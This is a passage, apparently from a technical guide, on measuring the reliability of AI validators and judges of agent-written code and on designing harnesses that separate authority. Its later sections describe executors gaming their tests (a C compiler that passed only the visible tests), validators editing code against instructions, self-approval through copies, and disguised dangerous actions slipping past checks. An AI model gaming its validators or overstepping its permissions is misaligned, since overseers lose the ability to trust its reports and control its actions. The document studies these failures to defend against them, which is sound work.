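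Suppose two validators each miss a share f of wrong programs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is:

f² + ρf(1 − f)

If two validators each miss a fraction f = 0.2 of wrong programs and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of wrong programs. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. The second validator then misses 60% of the wrong programs that got past the first, compared with 20% of all wrong programs.

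The effect on the evidence record follows from the earlier example, in which the executor is right 60% of the time and a validator passes 95% of correct work. Suppose the harness admits only work that both validators pass, and their false blocks have the same correlation as their misses:

| Correlation | Wrong work that both pass | Share of the record that is correct | Chance that 25 entries are all correct |
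|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 97.1% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 94.5% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 92.0% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 87.7% | 4% |

A second validator with a correlation of 0.5 still improves on the first alone (last row). But a developer who assumes independence would expect nearly half of such projects to be free of errors, when about one in eight actually are.

### Panels and weighted votes

For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, statisticians estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of evidence:

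effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation (ρ) of 0.391 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The paper also reports that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when almost none would be expected if the judges were independent. Often they had all seen a contradiction that wasn't there.

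*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt did not remove the judges' shared errors. Even a unanimous vote should therefore count for less than the number of judges suggests. Neither panel judged code, so the independence of a panel of code validators would need to be measured separately.

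Weighting validators' votes by accuracy doesn't correct for shared errors. If two of three validators run on the same model and always make the same errors, they decide every case under equal voting, and the third has no influence. Giving more accurate validators more weight can make this worse, since accurate models tend to share their mistakes. A better rule would count the two copies as one vote.

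*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) includes such a limit in a panel of validators that approves changes to cloud systems, such as opening a firewall. The panel must draw on different models and different roles, for example a security auditor and a database administrator, and some roles have a veto. If validators share a model family and nobody has measured their errors, the system may treat those errors as perfectly correlated. In He and Yu's own tests, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%.

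If approval had to be unanimous, three independent validators with that error rate would approve about 0.6% of unsafe changes, and four would approve about 0.1%. The panel therefore did as well as three or four such validators, which is surprising given how strongly judges' errors correlate elsewhere. The vetoes and separate roles may explain some of this. But He and Yu excluded ambiguous cases from this result, and validators seem most likely to share a misreading in those cases.

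For the payment service, a second validator would probably catch more of the errors the first one misses if it used a different kind of evidence. For example, the first could be a language model that reads the code, and the second a script that tests retries, because the script's errors would have little to do with how a language model reads code. Both can still be wrong about what counts as a retry if they rely on the same misreading of the specification.

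## How can a validator's reliability be measured?

A developer can most directly measure s, a validator's chance of passing correct work, and f, its chance of passing wrong work, by giving it programs they already know are correct or wrong.

### Planted faults

For the payment service, a developer can plant a fault in a correct version and submit it as if an executor had written it. The fault that ties keys to the login session is a good choice because an ordinary retry test doesn't expose it. After many trials with different faults, the share of faulty versions that the validator passes is an estimate of f.

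Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a ">" in place of "≥". A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches. One mutant of the payment service might never store the key. Another might keep each key for 23 hours instead of 24, but if the specification sets no time limit, a validator that passes this mutant has made no mistake. Some mutants behave exactly like the original. According to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), no program can identify all of these, though they usually make up a negligible share.

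Simple mutants can be too easy to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model receives a correct program and its tests, and must write a mutant that passes those tests but fails a stronger hidden set. Sion and April chose their 46 faults by the same rule. But someone has to check what the model writes. In *StaAgent* (2025), which tests bug-scanning tools, models had to rewrite buggy programs without changing their behaviour. Only 69% of the rewrites were valid, and sometimes the model fixed the bug.

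The main weakness of planted faults is that they may not resemble the mistakes agents make. A mutant is a correct program with one fault added. An executor that misunderstands a requirement such as "retry" builds the whole program around that mistake, and a validator that catches every deleted line could still accept the result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined tests written by 11 models. It found that mutation scores can indicate how well the tests catch real bugs if the program starts without bugs and the tests are meant to catch later mistakes, which isn't the case for an executor's first draft.

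Agents' own mistakes make better test cases, though they take more work to collect. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how models from two families searched SWE-Gym, a set of bug-fixing tasks, for wrong patches that had passed the tests. The researchers turned the inputs that exposed these patches into 493 new tests. The labels were imperfect. When two of the researchers each checked 15 of the patches labelled wrong, one agreed with the label on 10 and the other on 12.

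### Correct programs and repaired bugs

To measure false blocks, a developer needs correct programs, which should differ in ways the specification allows. For example, one payment service might respond to a retry with the original receipt, and another with a notice that the payment has already gone through. A validator that rejects the second has a false oracle, which a developer with only one reference program might never discover. These programs still can't cover every correct design an executor might produce, and someone has to confirm that each one is correct.

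A repaired bug provides an incorrect and a correct version of the same program. A useful test must fail before the fix and pass after it. For the login fault, the test would pay, log in again and retry. A test that passes on both versions doesn't detect the bug, and one that fails on both is broken or checks for different behavior.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a third version of the code, from before the bug existed. They built SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 real code changes that introduced security flaws. Where possible, they ran the same input on all three versions and required the failure to be absent before the bug was introduced, present while it existed, and absent again after the fix. Build errors, unrelated crashes and timeouts didn't count. Mechanical checks settled 217 cases, and people decided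 the other 48.

A test can still satisfy the rule for the wrong reason. If the fix for the login fault also rewords a message, a test that checks for the new wording will fail before the fix and pass after it, even if the test never sends a retry. The rule also covers only known bugs.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, combine several of these methods in one set of candidates. For the payment service, it could look like this:

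| Candidate | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Stores keys by account | Pass |
| Equivalent | Does the same, but answers a retry in different words | Pass |
| Near-miss | Stores keys by login session | Reject |
| No-op | The service as it was before anyone worked on retries | Reject |

They also require the validator to give the same verdicts in three runs. Deleting any one of the validator's checks should change at least one verdict. If none does, no candidate tests that check, and the developer has no evidence that it works.

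Such candidates exposed faults in validators that researchers already rely on. On 33 of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, the official validator rejected the no-op but accepted a near-miss. On another 23 tasks, an agent could get full marks by doing nothing. On 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written validators, the validator gave full marks to the correct patch with one section removed.

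### How many samples are enough?

Suppose the validator rejects all 60 of the wrong programs it receives. Its f could still be above zero. If it were 5%, the chance of 60 correct rejections in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which is unlikely but possible. The upper 95% bound is the value of f at which this chance is exactly 5%. For n wrong programs and no false passes:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

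With 60 programs the bound is 4.9%, and a bound of 1% takes about 300.

When some wrong programs pass, the estimate is just as rough. If 12 of 60 pass, f is about 20%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 32%. In the running example, where the executor is right 60% of the time and s is 0.95, the correct share of the record could then be anywhere from 82% to 92%, and the chance that 25 entries are all correct could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

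Only wrong programs help to estimate f. An executor that is right 60% of the time produces 60 wrong programs in about 150 attempts, but one that is right 95% of the time needs about 1,200. This is a good reason to plant faults despite their weakness.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. Sixty mutants that each delete a line from the same function are closer to one test than to sixty. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 code repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, 18.8% of the simulations showed a false difference between the systems. Treating each repository as one unit lowered this to 3.5%.

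### Correcting a pass rate

Once a developer knows s and f, the validator's pass rate reveals how often the executor is right. The pass rate q combines correct work that passes and wrong work that passes:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p, the share of attempts that are correct, gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a validator passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones. If it passes 65% of all attempts, then an estimated (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 60%, are correct. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The estimator corrects only the average, so it can't identify which of the passing programs are wrong.

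Dividing by s − f magnifies any error in the measurements. With the values above, an error of one percentage point in q changes p by 1.3 points. For a poor validator with s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, it would change p by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(s − f)². Uncertainty about f also makes the estimate of p less precise. If f lies anywhere from 12% to 32%, a pass rate of 65% means that between 53% and 64% of attempts are correct.

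The correction fails completely if the validator never reports a defect, because the formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that monitored transaction agents in live use and detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch, it reported no defects, while people confirmed 23.

### Why error rates don't carry over to another executor

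A validator's s and f depend on whose work it judges, as Iyengar's data showed for f. Ameur and colleagues derived how far the corrected rate goes wrong when a developer measures s and f on one executor and uses them for a second. Let s′ and f′ be the true values for the second executor, and p the share of its work that is correct. The error is:

(p(s′ − s) + (1 − p)(f′ − f)) / (s − f)

Suppose executor A is right 65% of the time and executor B 60%. The developer measured s = 0.95 and f = 0.2 on A, but B's mistakes are subtler, and the validator passes 40% of them. The validator therefore passes 68.75% of A's work and 73% of B's. The correction gives the right figure for A, 65%, but gives 70.7% for B, almost 11 points too high, so the developer would choose the worse executor.

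A different mix of tasks can have the same effect. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three language-model judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest. They did not repeat the analysis, and they point out that length may not be the cause. In their own simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Kim, Garg and colleagues likewise advise measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

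Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the results. Suppose the validator passes 650 of 1,000 programs, and people check a random tenth, 65 that passed and 35 that didn't. They find that 8 of the passing programs are wrong and 3 of the rejected ones are correct. Scaling up by ten gives:

650 − 80 + 30 = 600 correct programs

This works whatever the validator's errors are like, because the programs people check are chosen at random. It assumes that the people are right, and it is imprecise, with a margin of about six points either way in this example. Ameur and colleagues' full method adds a statistical model that predicts the unchecked results, and the method remains unbiased even if the model is wrong. In the simulation where the shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points, audits kept bias below 0.3 points.

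### When nobody knows the right answers

When the correct answers aren't known, a developer can compare validators with each other. Any disagreement proves that one of them is wrong. If two validators disagree on 18.5% of programs, their average error rate must be at least 9.25%.

Agreement between validators is weak evidence that they are reliable. If two validators each accept 95% of correct programs (s = 0.95) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2), and the executor is right 60% of the time, each validator judges 89% of programs correctly. They agree on 81.5% of programs if their errors are independent. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every program but are no more accurate.

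SecPRBench relies partly on agreement between two models. Claude Opus 5.5 decided whether a review had identified the right flaw, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes. Yang, Yang and colleagues therefore checked by hand 25 randomly chosen verdicts on which the models agreed, and found no errors. By the formula for zero errors, the two models could still be wrong on up to 11% of the verdicts they agree on.

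The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, estimates each validator's s and f from the verdicts alone. It first treats the majority verdict on each program as the provisional answer and measures each validator's error rates against those answers. It then uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each program is to be correct, giving more weight to the more reliable validators. The two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes this as estimating reliability from disagreement.

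It can work because validators that respond to the truth tend to pass and reject the same programs. If validators j and k make independent errors, the covariance of their verdicts, which measures how far they vary together, is:

p(1 − p)(sⱼ − fⱼ)(sₖ − fₖ)

Three validators give three equations of this kind, and a fourth equation describes how the three validators' verdicts vary together. That is enough to find p and each validator's s and f, if each validator passes correct work more often than wrong work. Two validators are generally not enough to find these values.

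"Independent" here means that among correct programs, and separately among wrong ones, knowing whether one validator erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Suppose two of three validators run on the same language model and always return the same verdict, while the third often disagrees. Treating the two copies as never wrong fits these verdicts perfectly, so the statistical model estimates that they have perfect accuracy and attributes every disagreement to an error by the third, even if only the third interprets retries correctly.

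Comparing validators' votes cannot reveal an error they all make. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure based on how validators split their votes gives a panel that is unanimously wrong the same perfect score as one that is unanimously right. Combining votes can also be less accurate than relying on one good judge. On RewardBench, one of the datasets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge was right on 95.5% of items and did better than the combined panel.

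Dependence between judges' errors can also do little damage. When Ameur and colleagues made the errors of three simulated judges increasingly dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.85 to 3.4 points. It stayed below one point when people checked a random tenth of the results. A developer can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the damage is large or small, so even a few known answers are valuable. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that using these answers to measure the errors of a whole panel usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate judges.

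Capture-recapture estimates how many faults every validator has missed. Suppose one validator finds 12 bugs in the payment service, another finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all bugs, its 10 bugs imply a total of 15:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two validators found 14 different bugs between them, so about one remains. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls this calculation the Lincoln–Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes its use in deciding when to stop inspecting, and gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the calculation needs the number of bugs found by both inspectors, so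 someone has to decide which reports describe the same bug.

The estimate is too low when both validators find the easy bugs and miss the hard ones. SecPRBench contains 265 known flaws, so the estimate can be checked against the true total. GPT-6 Sol found 202 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, with 144 in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 208. The two models found 206 different flaws between them, so a developer would conclude that about two remained, when there were 59. Models from different companies also missed some of the same flaws. All eight agents missed the same 23, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

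Some versions of capture-recapture allow for bugs of unequal difficulty or finders of unequal skill, as *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) explains. They can do little to correct the undercount when no validator ever finds a certain kind of bug. False alarms inflate the estimated number of bugs if each validator reports different ones.

### Veritas writes validators without seeing a solution

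Most new tasks come without a validator, so Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a harness in which a coding agent writes one. The agent receives the task description and the starting files or data, but no reference solution, official tests or attempts at the task. It has to write a program that later inspects an attempt and returns pass or fail.

Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent. One is a list of the evidence the validator will receive, with a rule about which evidence takes precedence. In the payment service, the number of transactions in the database would override the executor's claim that it had prevented a duplicate. Another is a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, for obligations that a task leaves unstated. The agent uses this library only when the validator can see a record of what the executor did.

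The third is a set of nine principles for writing validators. They include judging results rather than details the task leaves open, rejecting an attempt that does nothing, and keeping each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. After the agent finishes, the harness runs the validator. If the validator crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the validator.

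Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as wrong.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best ordinary harness | Worst ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
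| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command line | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science, research work | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but by no more than 0.08. Two runs of the same Claude Code setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, so leads this small could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also designed Veritas on the tasks in the first two rows, which makes the last two a fairer test. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own Codex CLI did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where the two could be compared. The much larger gap between the best and worst harnesses is stronger evidence that the harness matters as well as the model.

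Many of the low scores came from missing verdicts. On Terminal-Bench, a harness called pi had the best agreement of all, 0.67, on the attempts it judged. But it returned no verdict on 67 of 189 attempts, and counting these abstentions as errors lowered its score to 0.05. Veritas left only 7 attempts without a verdict. Counting abstentions as errors makes sense in a fully automatic system, but a payment company might prefer abstentions to false passes, because it can send an unjudged program to a person.

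On SWE-bench Verified, the list of evidence mainly helped the agent deliver a working validator. Without it, missing verdicts rose from 15 to 46, while agreement on the rest barely changed. The principles mattered most on τ²-bench, where removing them lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.25, below plain OpenCode's 0.56. With more information but no principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

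False blocks were the most common mistake even with the principles. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's validators accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, though they rejected 97% of the no-ops and 89% of the damaged solutions. If these rates held for real attempts, the acceptance rate would be 0.45 for correct work (s) and at most 0.11 for incorrect work (f). An executor that is right 60% of the time would have a record that is about 86% correct, close to the 87.7% in the earlier example, but the validators would block more than half of its correct work. The rates may not hold for real attempts, since most of the attempts tested were artificial.

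### Language models as judges and reviewers of code

Benchmarks of language models as judges of code often measure something narrower than s and f. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), the judge has to pick the better response in each of 5,352 pairs. All the judges compared were much less accurate on it than on earlier benchmarks. A judge that always picked the better of two payment services could still pass a faulty one, since both might charge twice.

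*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested how much a judge helps when it chooses among three patches for each bug in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing at random would fix 76.1% of the bugs, and always choosing the best patch would fix 84.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the chosen patches fixed 78.2%, which is about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice.

A judge's score also depends on the conditions of the test. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that verdicts on code change with the model, the task format and the prompt. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), judges on one general benchmark are 5 to 18 points less accurate without the correct answer for comparison. A validator of new code never has that answer. Some judges are also inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the judge of MCP-Atlas,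 a benchmark of tool use, twice on identical input, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

Studies of review agents come closer to measuring false passes in practice. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. They had agents review each change using the standard review prompt from GitHub's Copilot CLI, without mentioning the bug. They counted a bug as found if the agent identified it in its first five comments. The table shows these results alongside those from SecPRBench, which covers only security flaws and does not limit the number of comments.

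| Reviewer | Changes | Known faults found | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Copilot CLI | 1,000 with bugs | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Copilot CLI | the same 1,000 | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 265 with security flaws | 55.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Security | the same 265 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 260 of the 265 | 73.8% | 2.5 |
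| Claude Opus 5.5, Defending Code | the same 260 | 81.5% | 8.4 |

Codex Security is OpenAI's plugin for security reviews, and Defending Code is Anthropic's reference harness for the same purpose. The plugin found fewer flaws than the plain agent, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's harness found more flaws but cost about ten times as much.

Even the best of these reviewers missed almost a fifth of the faults. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the benchmarks, as Yang, He and colleagues judged 3 of 40 sampled tasks invalid. But the agents' results also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's code, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The agents mostly read and searched the code, and Opus 5 ran it in fewer than one step in ten.

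A validator can miss a fault without giving a false pass. In 68% of the misses on SecPRBench, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A harness that blocks every change with a reported problem would have stopped these changes. But the executor might then have fixed something else and resubmitted the code with the flaw still in it.

Agents miss different kinds of fault in different studies. In *CR-Bench* (2026), all four agents missed every memory error. On SecPRBench, agents found 73% of memory flaws on average but only 52% of logic errors, a category that would include charging a customer twice.

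Neither of the two studies in the table measured false alarms. SecPRBench includes a repaired version of each change, but its rules give credit for reporting the old flaw only if it is still in the code. No agent received credit for reporting the flaw in the repaired versions, and a judge that followed the rules would have given none even to an agent that wrongly reported it. Extra comments don't measure false alarms either, since some may describe real bugs that nobody has confirmed.

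Developers' reactions provide some evidence. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined their feedback on CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent, and found that a main weakness was the agent's misunderstanding of the code. Yang, He and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones. Because developers may reject correct comments, the rejection rate can't be treated as a false-alarm rate.

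### When to test

Before a validator starts work on the payment service, the developer should test it on at least 60 varied wrong programs, or 300 if a double charge would be harmful enough to justify a 1% bound. Some should contain planted faults, and others real mistakes made by the executor that the service will use. The developer should also include a similar number of correct programs with different designs, and have the validator judge some programs several times to check whether its verdicts are stable. Developers often tune a validator's prompt until its judgements match their own, as Anthropic's engineer did. They should keep some programs out of the tuning, or the final test will only show that the prompt suits the examples it was tuned on.

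While the validator is in use, people should check a random sample of both its passes and its rejections. They can check more passes on requirements where a mistake would be expensive, as long as they record each result's chance of being selected and adjust for it when estimating the validator's reliability. When a fault is reported, such as a customer being charged twice, they should add the faulty program to the test set.

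Checking a validator's estimated reliability too often can mislead developers. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 results and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each result. The interval contained the true value at every point in only 53.5% of the series. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for constant checking, did so in 99.5%. Developers can use a confidence sequence or fix the dates for calculating the ordinary interval in advance.

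A change to the validator's model, prompt or tools calls for another run of the full test set. A new executor also requires new examples, because the old ones don't include its mistakes. So does a large change in the program, since *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that the quality of model-written tests fell substantially once the code changed. Until the new results are available, people could check every approval that affects payments.

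The developer should compare the old and new validators case by case, because a validator with a better average can still miss flaws that the old one caught. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws on SecPRBench that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but missed four that the older model had found. If one of those four were the login fault, the payment company would need a separate test for it before switching models.

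## What keeps the executor from influencing its own validation?

A validator's measured error rates hold only if its tests and permissions haven't changed since the measurement. If the executor can edit the tests, the validator may pass anything. Permissions can prevent such edits, but the executor can still revise its work until the validator passes it, and in doing so learn what the validator fails to check.

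### Adding agents or requiring them

Suppose the executor can edit a payment service's retry tests. It may have a good reason to change one, since some tests expect the wrong behavior. But if the executor misread "retry" when it wrote the code, the edited test will repeat that mistake and won't catch it.

The roles can also merge when a validator repairs the code, because it is then a co-author and nobody independent has judged the repair. TeamBench's validators repeatedly tried to edit the code when only a prompt told them not to. An executor can also approve its own work if it is allowed to start a copy of itself and accept the copy's approval.

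Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measure such arrangements by looking for the smallest group of agents or people who can bring about each outcome. If that group has one member, that member can act alone, however many other agents the system contains.

In LongHorizon-Harness, for example, the smallest group of roles that can get the retry requirement marked as completed in the record seems to be the validator and the task selector. But unless a program rejects entries that lack a clean finding, the task selector can write the entry alone.

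Adding an agent enlarges the smallest group only if the others can't act without it. Chen and colleagues call this authority separation, as opposed to authority replication, where the new agent can do the same things independently. In the running example, separating authority by requiring two independent validators to both approve cuts false passes from 20% of wrong work to 4%, while replicating it by accepting approval from either one raises them to 36%.

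Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of three coding tools: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. Some of the results were:

| Tool and mode | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Average size of the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.00 |
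| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model as reviewer | 552 | 2.84 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds little to what the tool can do, but it removes the reviewer from 279 outcomes, which raises the share of outcomes the main agent can produce alone from 53% to 100%. In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent loses its file editor but keeps its command shell, so the possible outcomes are the same as in Build mode. OpenCode's helper agents also duplicate authority, and even the one for exploring code can produce all 537 outcomes alone.

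Gemini CLI's reviewer separates authority because nearly every outcome needs one more participant when it is in use. Codex also has a mode in which a model reviews requests, but that reviewer can cause 134 of the outcomes without the main agent, so it does more than judge requests.

These figures describe what is possible, not how often it happens. In them, a reviewer counts as a full participant even if it approves everything, and Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission requests. The 599 outcomes are general, so a developer who wants to protect an evidence record would have to add outcomes such as "a test changes after approval".

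### Approval that names the exact bytes

A validator could approve one version of the payment code while the executor releases another. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness developed at Amazon that guards against this. The harness bars any party from both writing and running code, and it requires each approval to specify the exact bytes it covers.

In the simplest case, an agent edits a file of build commands and a person approves it. The harness calculates the file's hash, a short code that changes if any byte changes, and stores it where no agent can write. It runs the file only if the hash still matches, so any later edit cancels the approval.

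The same rule can divide a build between two agents. The builder writes and compiles the program but can't run the result. The runner receives the finished program, can't change it, and can write only to an empty output folder. Compiling can execute code, so the build needs a sandbox too.

Agents often write better programs when they can run them, as Claude Opus 5 did on the finite element tasks, so applying the rule to all of an executor's work would often make its programs worse. A developer could instead let the executor run a scratch copy freely and apply the rule only to the runs that produce evidence.

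Eisenach and colleagues used 37 Terminal-Bench tasks to measure some of the drawbacks of restricting an agent's tools. They ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each task. With a command shell, the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without the shell, it had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance, and it solved 27.0% at least once. They describe this as about two thirds of the performance with the shell, but the restricted agent had just over half as many successful attempts (18 compared with 34).

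Having a second model review each shell command had less effect on the share of tasks solved, which changed by no more than one or two percentage points either way (less than one task). However, the agent and reviewer together made about 85% more model calls. The harness was also untuned, and Claude Code with all its permission checks switched off solved 59.5% of tasks.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compares enforced rules with instructions in a prompt. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval for dangerous operations, then asked them to judge sample cases. They let 78.1% of the dangerous operations through. This figure includes cases where a model asked for confirmation, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. Across five runs, the models gave the same answer every time for only 49% to 71% of cases.

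The enforced design has a planner, an executor, an auditor, and a gate that applies fixed rules without a language model. Disguised dangerous actions succeeded 98.3% of the time with no control, 30.8% with the design but no sandbox, and 7.7% with the design inside an operating-system sandbox. In a set of 31 cases involving changes after approval or misuse of an approval, checking the exact bytes before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

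However, the design also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), while the three models stopped at most 1 in 30. Jing traces the refusals to a mismatch between the folders allowed by the gate and those allowed by the sandbox, which a developer could correct. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from one researcher and one computer, and the 7.7% relies on a simulation of the sandbox. In the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attempts succeeded, a similar rate, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

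### A test that ends the loop acts as a reward

Even with perfect permissions, an executor that works until its tests pass is optimising for those tests. The harness keeps versions that pass more tests and discards the others, so anything the tests don't measure can get worse unnoticed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

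Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure this with two sets of tests:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Their 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests check one feature at a time, while hidden tests check combinations of features, all of which the specification requires. For the payment service, one visible test might retry a payment, another might refund one, and a hidden test would retry a payment and then refund it.

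Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Four of the programs show what a gap can mean:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database whose features worked only separately | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler that worked only on the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| An earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
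| C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The agent wrote the genuine compiler before the fake one, but the harness selected the fake because it passed more visible tests. A small gap between the visible and hidden scores means only that the visible score is a fair guide to the hidden one. It doesn't mean that the program is good, since the genuine compiler failed more than half of the hidden tests.

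Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. They found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, each feature worked but the features didn't work together, as in the SQL database. Tests of combinations are also harder, so an honest but limited programmer would leave a gap too. The cause makes little difference, though, to a developer deciding whether to release the program.

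The gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues explain that larger programs have many more interactions between features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950.

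The number of visible tests may matter as much as program size. The long tasks had about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same average number of visible tests (54 versus 53). Some of the growth could therefore come from having fewer tests per line of code, and a developer who added tests as the program grew might see less of it.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably narrow the gap. In an earlier study by the same team, agents tried to speed up GPU code. The difference between how often they improved the public measure and how often they improved real performance grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

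That study also tested whether a model can correct this by reviewing its own work. Each time the agent reached a new best score, it checked its changes for signs that it was exploiting the measure. On the graphics tasks, the share of runs that improved only the public measure fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark of planning and packing problems, that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Using one model as both author and judge therefore gives little protection, and the study's other tests suggest that the result depends on when the review happens.

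### Validators as training rewards

Some developers train the executor on the validator's verdicts, so that it produces more of whatever passed. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no fixed validator stays useful under this training. A validator checks only an approximation of what the user wants, so the training also rewards work that passes the check without doing what the user intended.

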